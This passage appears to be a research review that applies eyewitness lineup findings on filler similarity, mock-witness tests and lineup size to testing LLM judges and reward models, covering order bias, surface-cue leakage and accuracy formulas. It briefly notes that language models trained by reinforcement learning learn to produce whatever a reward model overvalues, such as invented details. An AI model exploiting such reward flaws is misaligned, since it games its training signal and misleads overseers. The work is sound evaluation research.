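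Language models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle, and their attention tends to favour earlier text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) discusses both tendencies as background to its tests of order effects. Most language models also process text in one direction, so their internal representation of the second response can depend on the first, but not the reverse. The judge therefore processes the two responses differently, even if its instructions tell it to ignore their order.

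The effect can be large. In that study, four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose one summary each time. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 24% of the pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%.

The preferred position differs from judge to judge. On another set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. In 794 of them, Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker preference for the second position.

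Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of MT-Bench comparisons in which each judge chose the response shown first was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. It was only 4.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so that model's strong preference in *BayesJudge* may be specific to summaries or to that study's instructions.

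Order effects can also cancel out, leaving an average near zero, if a judge favours the first response on some prompts and the second on others. Repeating a test in the same order doesn't reveal order effects either. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly consistent verdicts, but the rate at which it chose the first response was 12.5 percentage points away from 50%.

In signal detection terms, a preference for one position is a shift in the response criterion. If a judge has a d′ of 1.5 for single responses and compares its impressions of two responses without bias, it will choose correctly 86% of the time. Now suppose it favors the first response by half the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. Its accuracy rises to 94% when the correct response comes first and falls to 71% when it comes second. The average across both orders is 83%, so a test that always put the correct response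 first would overstate accuracy by 11 points.

If the judge's impressions stay the same when the tester swaps the responses, this bonus changes the verdict in 23% of pairs, those in which the impressions differ by less than the bonus. Order effects should therefore matter most when responses are close in quality, which is also when the judge is most useful to a system.

Testing both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of a fixed position, but it doesn't always restore the lost accuracy. If the judge gives only a verdict, each pair whose verdict changes with the order becomes a tie, and accuracy in the example stays at 83%. If the judge also reports how strongly it prefers one response, averaging the two strengths cancels the bonus, and accuracy returns to 86%.

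Order may matter less in comparisons between whole systems. *AgentLens* (2026) swapped the order in side-by-side reviews of coding agents. In both a close comparison and a lopsided one, each of the five measures favoured the same agent as before the swap. These measures are averages over many tasks, so individual verdicts may still have changed.

The effect of order can also depend on the superficial features that mislead judges. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges shown two identical plain responses always called them a tie. Order effects appeared only when one response included what looked like citations. For GPT-5.5, that response's share of wins differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders. A test with identical responses can therefore miss an order effect that appears when responses differ in style.

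Judging responses separately keeps their order from affecting the judgment, but it doesn't remove every effect of position. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested models that assign single items to ordered categories, such as ratings, and found that position still affected their answers. None of the corrections tested eliminated the bias.

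## How similar the wrong options should be

The choice of wrong options affects the result whether a judge sees the options one at a time or together. If the fillers in a lineup look nothing like the suspect, a witness can pick him out without remembering the culprit. If they look almost exactly like him, even a witness with a good memory will struggle. Wrong responses in a reward-model test cause the same two problems. But while the police want witnesses to be as accurate as possible, a tester wants a score that predicts how well the model will work in use, even if that score is low.

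### Two ways of choosing fillers

Police can choose fillers who match the witness's description of the culprit, or fillers who look like the suspect. Shen, Colloff and colleagues report in *Modeling Face Similarity in Police Lineups* (2022) that police mostly choose by likeness and researchers mostly by description. If a witness describes a clean-shaven white man in his twenties or thirties, five men who fit that description can still have very different eyes, noses and jaws. Choosing by likeness sets no limit on how similar the fillers should be, because an officer can always look for a closer match. Quite a few police departments choose the most similar fillers they can find.

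When the suspect is guilty, the witness can't use any feature he shares with all the fillers to identify him. Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lineup fairness* that even a perfect memory of the culprit would not help in a lineup of identical siblings.

The psychologists Wells, Rydell and Seelau argued in 1993 that fillers should share the features in the witness's description, so that the suspect doesn't stand out, but vary in everything else, so that the witness can use memory to tell the lineup members apart. They called this propitious heterogeneity. In their experiment, all the fillers fitted the description, but some closely resembled the suspect and others did not. The similar fillers lowered the hit rate without significantly changing the false identification rate.

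Descriptions are an imperfect guide, however. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* (McKinley and Peterson, 2023) notes that witnesses often leave out important details and that faces are hard to put into words. A suspect can therefore stand out because of something the witness remembers but never mentioned.

### When dissimilar fillers help

*Optimizing the Selection of Fillers in Police Lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested three levels of similarity on nearly 20,000 people. The researchers asked 103 people to describe a man shown stealing a laptop in a video. They then searched a collection of prison photographs and kept the 328 men who fitted the general description. Other participants rated how much each man looked like the thief. A man with an average rating became the innocent suspect, and another group rated how much the remaining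 327 looked like this suspect. The researchers then divided the fillers into thirds by similarity.

Each participant in the main experiments watched the video, played Tetris for five minutes and saw one lineup of six. In Experiment 1, the researchers chose fillers by their likeness to whichever suspect was in the lineup, guilty or innocent, as police can do. In Experiment 2, they chose fillers by their likeness to the thief even when he was absent, which police could do only if they already knew what he looked like. The researchers ran each experiment three times, and these are the combined results:

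| Similarity of fillers | Experiment 1: hits, false identifications | pAUC | Experiment 2: hits, false identifications | pAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64%, 5% | 0.023 | 62%, 10% | 0.007 |
| Medium | 61%, 5% | 0.022 | 59%, 5% | 0.008 |
| High | 52%, 5% | 0.020 | 49%, 3% | 0.010 |

(The areas cover false identification rates up to 5% in Experiment 1 and 3% in Experiment 2, so they are comparable only within an experiment.)

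In Experiment 1, dissimilar fillers produced 12 percentage points more hits than similar fillers and no more false identifications. In Experiment 2, dissimilar fillers increased both hits and false identifications, and similar fillers had the higher ROC curve. The differences in partial area under the curve (pAUC) are small. For Experiment 1, Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between low and high similarity on a one-tailed test of the combined data (p = 0.029), but no single run of that experiment showed a significant difference. In each experiment, the three conditions came out in the predicted order in two of the three runs.

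Colloff and colleagues explain the reversal with a model that counts matching features. Each face has 20 features, such as eye colour, and each feature has five possible settings. The witness remembers all 20 of the culprit's features and describes five of them to the police, so everyone in the lineup shares those five. An innocent person also matches each of the other 15 with a probability of one in five. That gives three matches by chance and eight in total, compared with 20 for the culprit. Each match adds 1 on average to the memory signal, and every feature adds random variation with a variance of 1. In a showup, discriminability is therefore

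$$d' = \frac{20-8}{\sqrt{20}} = 2.68.$$

If the fillers share none of the guilty suspect's 15 undescribed features, they average 5 matches, and he stands out from them by $(20-5)/\sqrt{20} = 3.35$. If they share eight of the 15, they average 13 matches, and he stands out by only 1.57.

An innocent suspect is different, because fillers who resemble him don't necessarily resemble the culprit. Suppose the culprit has blue eyes. The innocent suspect has blue eyes with a probability of 0.2, and so do fillers chosen to share his eye colour. Fillers chosen to have a different eye colour can have blue eyes only if he doesn't, which has a probability of 0.8, and then one in four of them will, so their probability is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2 again. Whichever way the police choose the fillers, they match the culprit's eye colour as often as the innocent suspect does. In this model, dissimilar fillers therefore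 make only a guilty suspect stand out more.

That is no longer true when the fillers resemble the absent culprit, as in Experiment 2. Similar fillers then match the witness's memory better than the innocent suspect does, so he blends in, as the guilty suspect does. Dissimilar fillers match it worse than he does, so both suspects stand out. If witnesses also discount the features that everyone in the lineup shares, the model's discriminability is 3.98 with similar fillers and 3.10 with dissimilar ones. The experiment also found higher discriminability with similar fillers.

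The innocent suspect in these experiments had only an average resemblance to the thief. The researchers' simulations suggest that dissimilar fillers leave the average risk to innocent suspects about the same, but lower it for those who look unlike the culprit and raise it for those who closely resemble him.

Shen and colleagues analyzed the same data, along with new data of their own, and concluded that witnesses consider how far the best-matching face stands out from the rest, rather than only how strongly it resembles the culprit. A scalar reward model cannot make this comparison because it scores each response separately. Any benefit dissimilar fillers bring by making the culprit more conspicuous is therefore limited to witnesses, and perhaps to judge models that are given several responses together.

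### Where the experiments conflict

Carlson and colleagues found in 2019 that very similar fillers make witnesses less accurate. In their first experiment, 100 students saw computer-generated faces for one second each. After each face, they did a word puzzle for a minute and then looked for that face in a lineup of six. The faces in each lineup were identical except for one, two or three features (the eyes, nose or mouth). The pAUC was 0.061 when one feature varied, 0.086 with two and 0.088 with three. When the culprit was absent, students picked someone 72% of the time if only one feature varied and 19% of the time if all three did.

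The second experiment compared the two ways of choosing fillers, using 1,965 people who had watched a video of a man grabbing a purse. Fillers chosen by likeness looked more like the suspect than fillers chosen by description, with average similarity ratings of 2.84 and 2.11 out of 7. Lineups matched to the suspect produced hits in 38% of cases and false identifications in 16%, compared with 57% and 21% for lineups matched to the description. The pAUC was higher for the description-matched lineups (0.052 against 0.037, p = 0.009).

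McKinley and Peterson expected a similar result but didn't find one. Their study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. They wanted a measure of similarity that didn't depend on people's ratings, so they downloaded 82,028 mugshots from the Florida prison service and used software to locate 68 points on each face. They used these points, each person's age, and the software's estimates of age and race to calculate how much any two faces of the same sex, race and age group differed.

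In the experiment, 406 people each studied 24 faces and took 24 lineup tests, with fillers at four distances from the suspect:

| Similarity of fillers | Hits | False identifications | pAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 7.8% | 0.022 |
| Medium–low | 76% | 6.0% | 0.021 |
| Medium–high | 77% | 4.8% | 0.023 |
| High | 73% | 3.9% | 0.025 |

The most similar fillers had the largest area, contrary to the prediction that dissimilar fillers would have an advantage. The researchers had planned one-tailed tests in the predicted direction, so this opposite result could not count as significant. The statistic comparing high with medium similarity corresponds to a two-tailed p of about 0.016, before correction for multiple comparisons.

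The low-similarity lineups were also biased. When witnesses picked someone from a lineup without the culprit, they chose the innocent suspect 30% of the time, compared with the 17% expected in a fair lineup of six. McKinley and Peterson matched the fillers only on age, sex and race, and a witness may have described more than that. They also drew both the culprit and the innocent suspect at random, so both tended to have fairly typical faces, and fillers who looked unlike one usually looked unlike the other.

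This probably explains much of the conflict. In Colloff and colleagues' first experiment, a filler's resemblance to the innocent suspect was almost unrelated to his resemblance to the thief. In their second experiment, and in McKinley and Peterson's work, fillers who looked more like the innocent suspect also looked more like the culprit. The results there follow the same pattern: as similarity rises, hits and false identifications both fall, while discriminability rises slightly.

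Older studies disagree on whether highly similar fillers reduce hits. McKinley and Peterson describe a meta-analysis of nine studies, by Fitzgerald and colleagues, in which highly similar fillers reduced false identifications compared with moderately similar ones and had no effect on hits. A later experiment by the same group found fewer hits, using digitally blended faces that were more alike than any photographs. The evidence against the two extremes is good, but the best level of similarity between them remains uncertain and probably depends on how much innocent suspects tend to look like culprits.

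### The mock-witness test

Police can check a lineup for bias before showing it to the real witness. In a mock-witness test, people who never saw the crime read the witness's description, look at the lineup and guess who the suspect is. If they pick the suspect more often than chance, something other than memory is making him stand out. *Evaluating Lineups You Or Others Have Created*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, recommends at least 30 mock witnesses and preferably 50. It mentions a case in which mock witnesses picked the suspect more often than chance even though the witness had said only that the offender looked like a waiter.

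In another case from the guide, 42 mock witnesses made these choices:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (suspect) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 2 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 9 | 3 |

The suspect received 14 choices, or 33%, which is twice what chance would give. The probability of so many by chance is about 0.01.

The choices also show how many of the six faces were plausible. A common measure of this effective size, developed by the psychologist Colin Tredoux, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If the choices are spread evenly over six faces, the effective size is 6, and if everyone picks the same face, it is 1. Here it is

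$$\frac{42^2}{2^2+13^2+1^2+14^2+9^2+3^2} = \frac{1764}{460} = 3.83.$$

A lineup of six photographs therefore worked like a lineup of fewer than four. The guide's simpler method gives nearly the same number. Three faces each drew more than seven choices, the number an even split would give, so each counts as one face. The other three drew six choices in total, so together they count as about 0.85 of a face, which brings the total to about 3.85.

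Effective size does not depend on which face is the suspect's. If the suspect had been in position 3, which only one person chose, the effective size would still have been 3.83, although the lineup would have been biased in his favour. A test for bias must therefore also measure the share of people who chose the suspect.

A good result from mock witnesses also doesn't guarantee a fair test. One lineup in Carlson and colleagues' purse experiment had an effective size of 5.09, the highest of their description-matched lineups, yet actual witnesses picked its innocent suspect 33% of the time, more often than in any other lineup. The researchers looked at the photographs again and could not see why. Mock witnesses know only the description, so they can't detect a likeness to the culprit that the description omits.

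### Surface cues in benchmark pairs

A reward model test is like a biased lineup if the correct response can be recognised by its length, style or author. The model can then pass the test without judging correctness.

The mathematics pairs in RewardBench had this problem. As *AceMath* (2024) explains, a person wrote the correct solution in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. People's solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than a model's, so a reward model could score well by preferring shorter solutions. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) built a replacement, RewardMATH, in which GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions so that both correct and wrong solutions came from models. Accuracy had exceeded 95% on the RewardBench pairs, but most reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH.

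The two figures exaggerate the effect of style, because RewardMATH compares each correct solution with nine wrong ones, so guessing would succeed only 10% of the time. The change in rankings is better evidence. One small model near the top of RewardBench's mathematics ranking scored lower on RewardMATH than the model at the bottom of that ranking. RewardMATH scores also correlated strongly with how well language models performed after optimisation against each reward model, while RewardBench scores showed almost no correlation. Kim and colleagues changed both the style and the number of solutions, and they consider both changes important.

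In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) controlled style more directly. They had GPT-4o write both the correct and the wrong response for all but 284 of their 1,327 prompts. Those 284 were harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the correct refusals and an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong. For general questions, they had the model insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked the result. They then produced three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with headings and other formatting.

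Each prompt therefore gives nine comparisons. In three, both responses have the same style. In three "easy" ones, the correct response is more elaborate, and in three "hard" ones, the wrong response is. A model that always preferred the more elaborate response would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. One leading model of the time scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, another model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

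Correct and wrong responses still differed somewhat in length even when they shared a style. The detailed plain-text answers to general questions averaged 351 tokens (words or parts of words) when correct and 406 when wrong, so a preference for length would still lower a model's accuracy there. In mathematics the averages were almost identical, at 500 and 504.

A score below 50% on hard comparisons doesn't mean that a model can't recognise errors. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) compares a standard reward model with two attempts to make it less biased, one by the study's own method and one by a correction for length alone:

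| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Study's method | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length correction | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Signal detection theory accounts for the first row with two numbers. If the correct response leads by 0.5 standard deviations on content and the more elaborate response gets a bonus of 0.68, the predicted accuracies are 88%, 69% and 43%, close to the actual ones. The model judges content equally well in all three columns, which differ only in which response, if either, gets the bonus.

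The length correction raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 30 points, but accuracy on responses of the same style fell slightly. The model had become biased towards short responses, which helps when the wrong response is the long one, but it had not become better at judging content. A benchmark made up only of hard comparisons would have ranked this model first, so testers need some comparisons in which style favours the right response and some in which it favours the wrong one.

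### Matching style without matching substance

Propitious heterogeneity suggests a rule for wrong responses: they should share whatever is irrelevant to correctness and be free to differ in substance. For scalar reward models, the case for this rule doesn't depend on psychology. It follows from a formula that Shen and colleagues use for choices between two similar items. If the scores of the correct and wrong responses have a correlation of $\rho$ across pairs, the share of correct choices is

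$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right).$$

Making the wrong response more similar can reduce d′, which lowers accuracy, and can raise $\rho$, which increases it. The balance depends on what the responses come to share:

| Wrong response | d′ | ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style varies at random | 1.5 | 0 | 86% |
| Same style, different substance | 1.5 | 0.5 | 93% |
| Same style, almost the same substance | 0.75 | 0.5 | 77% |

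In the second row, a long correct response is always paired with a long wrong one, so the model's bias toward length cancels out and the test measures its judgment of substance with less noise. In the third row, the error is harder to detect, so the test measures a more demanding skill.

The first row assumes that style is unrelated to correctness. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs the two were correlated, so matching the answers' style removes an undeserved advantage instead of noise. Accuracy then falls, but the lower figure better measures how well the model recognizes correct answers.

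Length can matter, though. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)* analyses how people rated responses in conversations with language models. Of the features studied, response length was the most strongly associated with the ratings, after controlling for the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen. Length is only a distraction in a benchmark meant to test correctness, but equalising it in a benchmark meant to predict what people like removes part of what the benchmark should measure.

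### Mock witnesses for a benchmark

Testers can run a version of the mock-witness test by hiding the prompt and asking a model to choose between the responses, or by training a simple classifier only on surface features such as length and punctuation. Neither has the information needed to judge whether a response answers the prompt. If either one still picks the correct response more often than chance, the responses may contain cues that reveal which one is correct.

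*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes such a test, which Namjoo and colleagues ran the same year on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions with correct and incorrect answers. Their classifier used six features, covering negation, hedging and length, and was not given the question. The area under its ROC curve was 0.715. After they removed the pairs in which these features most revealed the correct answer, the area fell to 0.528, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and language models ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

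The steering study applied the same idea to its own data, which contain responses written with different degrees of warmth. A classifier using seven surface features sorted the responses into three levels of warmth with 65.6% accuracy, about twice the accuracy of guessing. With word count alone, accuracy was 48.3%.

Results can differ greatly within one benchmark. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the six parts of RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, for surface features that predict which response is better. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. That doesn't prove the pairs are free of predictive surface features, since the search could find only the kinds its designers had included. Carlson and colleagues' apparently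 fair lineup had the same weakness.

*Personalized RewardBench (2026)* includes such a check. Its builders trained classifiers on style alone and measured how much each response's wording overlapped with the user's stated requirements. The better responses shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much wording with those requirements as the worse ones, but the two were otherwise similar on the surface. The builders concluded that style didn't explain the difference.

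We could also adapt effective size to benchmarks, though it is not an established measure for them. If a surface classifier finds the correct response in 80% of pairs, the effective size is $1/(0.8^2+0.2^2)$, or 1.47 out of a possible 2.

A surface classifier is a closer match to the mock-witness test than a capable model with the prompt hidden. A mock witness can't tell from a photograph whether someone committed a crime, but a capable model can often see that a proof is invalid without knowing which problem it was meant to solve. The model's above-chance accuracy could therefore reflect real judgment. A surface classifier can't check a proof, so its success is a clearer warning that surface features give away the right answer.

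*RMGAP* (2026) avoids this problem by design. It starts with four responses in different styles and then adds a separate prompt to suit each one. For the topic of armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one suits a request for an explanation for teenagers at a workshop. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time, so it could put the right one first for only one prompt in four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the stronger reward models, averaged 70.0%. Bell and colleagues' football-fan experiment used the same principle: each photograph served as the guilty suspect for some participants and as an innocent suspect for others.

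### Searching for cues nobody thought of

All these checks depend on someone first suspecting a cue. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models do the suspecting. One model reads a set of responses with their scores and proposes features that the reward model might favour. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove a proposed feature while changing as little else as possible. The average change in score measures the bias:

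$$\text{bias} = \text{average of } \left[r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\right].$$

A feature counts as a bias if the reward model prefers responses with it while a strong judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers responses without it. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them, and repeats.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts. When users asked for the assistant's opinion on politics, the reward model tended to give higher scores to responses with three spaces between words instead of one. When users asked about events that had never happened, it scored responses with invented details 2.52 points higher on average, although the judge chose those responses only 16% of the time.

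Some biases depended on the topic. Turning a response into a list raised its score by 2.30 points when the prompt asked for everyday instructions, but by only 0.02 on average across a broad mixture of prompts. A tester who looked only at the overall average would have missed this bias.

Unlike ordinary fillers, which vary substance and hold style constant, these minimal edits change only one feature of style. They therefore show what a model wrongly rewards but not how well it recognises errors. A judge model decided which features were undesirable, so the test would miss any bias shared by the judge and the reward model. The researchers reduced this risk by checking by hand whether people would also dislike the features. *reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, also found that small changes to the text could push the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance. Training reward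 models to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult part of RewardBench.

Biases can also come from the pairs used in training. In one control data set from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred response was more polite, but also 29% longer, with 37% more hedging words. After training on this data, the model's preferences correlated more strongly with hedging (0.26, up from 0.07). Checks for surface cues are therefore worth running on training data as well as on tests.

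### Whether the hardest wrong answers are the best

Easy wrong answers can make a weak judge look strong. In Landesberg's study of GPT-5 as a judge, each prompt also had a fifth response that a language model had deliberately made unhelpful. The main results left it out. Adding it changed every measure:

| Responses included | Correlation across all responses | Sign agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
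| Four ordinary ones | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| Those four and the bad one | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

Sign agreement is the share of pairs, leaving out ties, in which the judge prefers the same response as the reference scores. The judge was no better than before at telling ordinary responses apart. It agreed with the reference on 98.2% of the pairs that included a bad response. These pairs rarely tied, so they had a large influence on sign agreement, and the three percentages imply that they made up about two thirds of the pairs counted.

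A test should include easy wrong answers as well as hard ones. Suppose model A is right on 95% of easy pairs and 70% of hard ones, while model B is right on 85% and 75%. B will score higher on a test of only hard pairs. But if four in five of the system's actual choices are easy, A will be right 90% of the time and B 83%. A single average also hides which model is better at each difficulty, so testers should report results for easy and hard pairs separately.

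Hard pairs are also more likely to have the wrong label. For its mathematics problems, *RewardBench 2* (2025) used the majority answer from a group of models as the reference and a small language model to check whether each response matched it. The paper acknowledges that these checks were not perfect. Occasional labelling mistakes matter little when most models score 70%, but they can decide the ranking when the best models score above 95%.

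Some errors are hard to obtain from current models. *RewardBench 2* needed responses that wrongly complied with harmful requests, but most recent models correctly refused. It therefore had to use a wide range of models and instruct some of them to misbehave. Such responses may have a recognisable style, which would bring back the kind of cue that RewardMATH was designed to remove.

Landesberg recommends testing judges on close alternatives like those they will compare in use. For best-of-N, these are several responses from the same language model to the same prompt. The responses usually share much of their style and differ in substance as much as the model's answers normally do, so they come close to propitious heterogeneity without any special effort. In a small trial of this kind with 24 prompts, the correlation across all responses was 0.70, but the judge picked the best of four only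 27.4% of the time, barely above chance, and recovery was 2.2%.

If a reward model will be used for reinforcement learning, a tester can also add wrong responses that have the features a bias search has found, even if the current language model seldom writes them. The language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overvalues, so wrong answers that were rare at the start may become common. This recommendation is an inference from how training works, but it is consistent with the strong correlation Liu and colleagues report between RM-Bench scores and the performance of language models after reinforcement learning.

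## How many options to show

American police usually show a witness six faces and British police nine, while Germany recommends at least eight. Reward-model benchmarks use two, four, ten or 32 responses. Going from one option to several gives the judge something to compare, but each option after that mainly adds another wrong choice. Experiments on witnesses show that adding the first few options has a different effect from adding more.

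### From one face to twelve

*The number of fillers may not matter* (2022) tested 10,433 people, who saw either a showup or a simultaneous lineup of 3, 6, 9 or 12 faces. Discriminability was better in lineups than in showups, but it did not improve beyond three faces. The only effect of a larger lineup was that witnesses picked the suspect less often, whether he was guilty or innocent. *The effect of lineup size on eyewitness identification accuracy* (Akan, 2018) found the same pattern in two experiments. In one, 4,401 people each saw one video and one lineup. The other tested 105 people repeatedly with 60 photographs.

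The feature-detection theory predicts this result, since a witness needs only a few fillers to see which features everyone in the lineup shares. But the theory isn't needed to explain the result, because the simulated witnesses of Wetmore and colleagues also did equally well with 3, 6 and 12 faces, even though they could not discount shared features.

Extra fillers do change how often each kind of error happens. *A meta-analysis of lineup size effects on eyewitness identification* (2021) combined 14 experiments with 17,088 participants. Larger lineups protected innocent suspects better but made guilty ones harder to identify. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions*, found the same trade-off using the football-fan videos. They avoided two weaknesses of earlier studies. Each lineup without the culprit had a designated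 innocent suspect, so they didn't have to estimate his risk by dividing all the picks by the number of faces. They also drew the fillers for small lineups at random from those in the large ones, so the two sizes did not differ in who the fillers were. These are the results for simultaneous lineups, with d′ calculated from the rates:

| Faces | Hits | False identifications | Filler picks, culprit absent | d′ |
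|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Experiment 1) | 49% | 18% | 24% | 0.87 |
| 6 (Experiment 1) | 37% | 11% | 33% | 0.88 |
| 2 (Experiment 2) | 55% | 26% | 12% | 0.77 |
| 5 (Experiment 2) | 41% | 15% | 29% | 0.82 |

The better lineup size depends on how many suspects are guilty and how bad each error is. In Experiment 1, going from three faces to six lost about 12 correct identifications per 100 guilty suspects and prevented about 7 false ones per 100 innocent suspects. If a false identification is ten times as bad as a missed culprit, the larger lineup is better when fewer than 85% of suspects are guilty. If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold drops to 37%. In the meta-analysis, too, larger lineups did less harm overall for most possible proportions of guilty suspects under the ten-to-one weighting.

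*Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* (Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of lineup size depends on the scoring rule. In the study, 1,584 students watched short videos of thefts and looked for the thieves in lineups of 6, 9 or 12 faces. The share of all decisions that were correct fell from 65.8% with 6 faces to 60.5% with 9 and 56.2% with 12. The estimated chance that an identified suspect was guilty did not differ significantly, at 92.3%, 93.4% and 94.7%. Filler picks count as errors in the first measure but are left out of the second. Reward-model benchmarks report something like the first, so we should expect their scores to fall as they add options, even if the models are equally good.

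### A lower score for the same ability

Wixted and Mickes treat a six-person lineup with the culprit present as one random draw from the distribution of signals for guilty faces and five from the distribution for innocent ones. The same description fits a benchmark question with one correct response and several wrong ones, except that the reward model has to choose. It gets the question right if the correct response's score, $x$, is higher than every other score. One wrong response scores below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)$, and if the scores are independent, all $m-1$ of them do so with probability $\Phi(x)^{m-1}$. Averaging over the possible values of $x$ gives the accuracy among $m$ options:

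$$P(m) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{m-1}\,\phi(x-d')\,dx,$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. For pairs this reduces to $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$.

| Options | Guessing | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 1, chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 92% | 52% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 82% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 67% | 27% |
| 32 | 3% | 17% | 48% | 14% |

A model that is right on 76% of pairs is therefore right on only 55% of sets of four, even though its ability is the same. Cubing 0.76 would give 44%, which is too low because all three comparisons involve the same correct response. If that response scores high enough to beat one wrong response, it will probably beat the others too.

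The last column applies the usual correction for guessing, $(P - 1/m)/(1 - 1/m)$, which sets guessing at 0% and a perfect score at 100%. The corrected score still falls from 52% to 14%. The correction would work if a model either identified the right answer or guessed at random. But when evidence comes in degrees, each extra wrong response raises the chance that one of them scores unusually high.

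This may also explain why Menne and colleagues concluded that witnesses detect the culprit better in smaller lineups, although the d′ values in the table hardly change. Their model assumes that a witness either detects the culprit or does not. Solving its equations for the simultaneous lineups that included the culprit gives a detection probability of about 0.36 with three faces and 0.27 with six, and about 0.40 with two faces and 0.28 with five. If witnesses had to choose a face, this probability would equal the score corrected for guessing, which falls as lineups get larger even when d′ is constant. Real witnesses can reject the lineup, so the fall is smaller. For simulated witnesses with a d′ of 1.2 and a criterion of 1, the model's detection probability would drop from 0.43 with three faces to 0.38 with six.

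That is about half the drop between three and six faces in the experiment, so there may be another cause as well. Menne and colleagues suggest that processing more faces leaves witnesses less attention for the culprit's face. A judge model that reads a long list might have the same problem, but a scalar reward model can't.

### When the scores are correlated

The formula assumes that scores are independent, but they rarely are. As with pairs, anything that moves all the scores together cancels out, which makes the choice easier. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, d′ in the formula becomes $d'/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. *Enabling witnesses to actively explore faces and reinstate study-test pose* and *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* describe a similar effect in models of eyewitness memory, where correlated signals from the faces in a lineup can improve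 discriminability.

The wrong responses can also resemble one another without resembling the correct one, for example if all three contain the same algebra mistake. A reward model that scores one of them below the correct response will probably score the other two below it as well, so the test is easier than it would be with three different mistakes. If all three wrong responses get the same score, a set of four is no harder than a pair.

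| Scores, with d′ = 1 | Pairs | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76% | 55% |
| All four correlated at 0.5 | 84% | 68% |
| Only the wrong ones correlated at 0.5 | 76% | 62% |
| Wrong ones identical | 76% | 76% |

The number of responses in a set, like the number of photographs in a lineup, can overstate how many real alternatives there are. When Fitzgerald and colleagues doubled their lineups from 6 faces to 12, the effective size rose only from 4.0 to 6.6.

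### A check on real reward models

*RMGAP*, in which each prompt calls for one of four styles of response, makes it possible to test the formula, because it reports accuracy on pairs and on sets of four for the same responses. The table shows the results for five scalar reward models and what the formula predicts from their accuracy on pairs:

| Reward model | Pairs | Four options, predicted | Four options, actual |
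|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 44.4% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 43.6% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 38.0% | 39.3% |

The predictions are close but all slightly too low, so the models do slightly better on sets of four than their accuracy on pairs predicts. We would expect this if some prompts are easier for a model than others, since on an easy prompt it will usually score the right response above all three wrong ones. The lower scores on sets of four therefore reflect the same ability on a harder question. *RMGAP* instead interprets them as a sign that reward models can't reliably find the best response among several candidates, and warns that high accuracy on pairs may not carry over to best-of-N.

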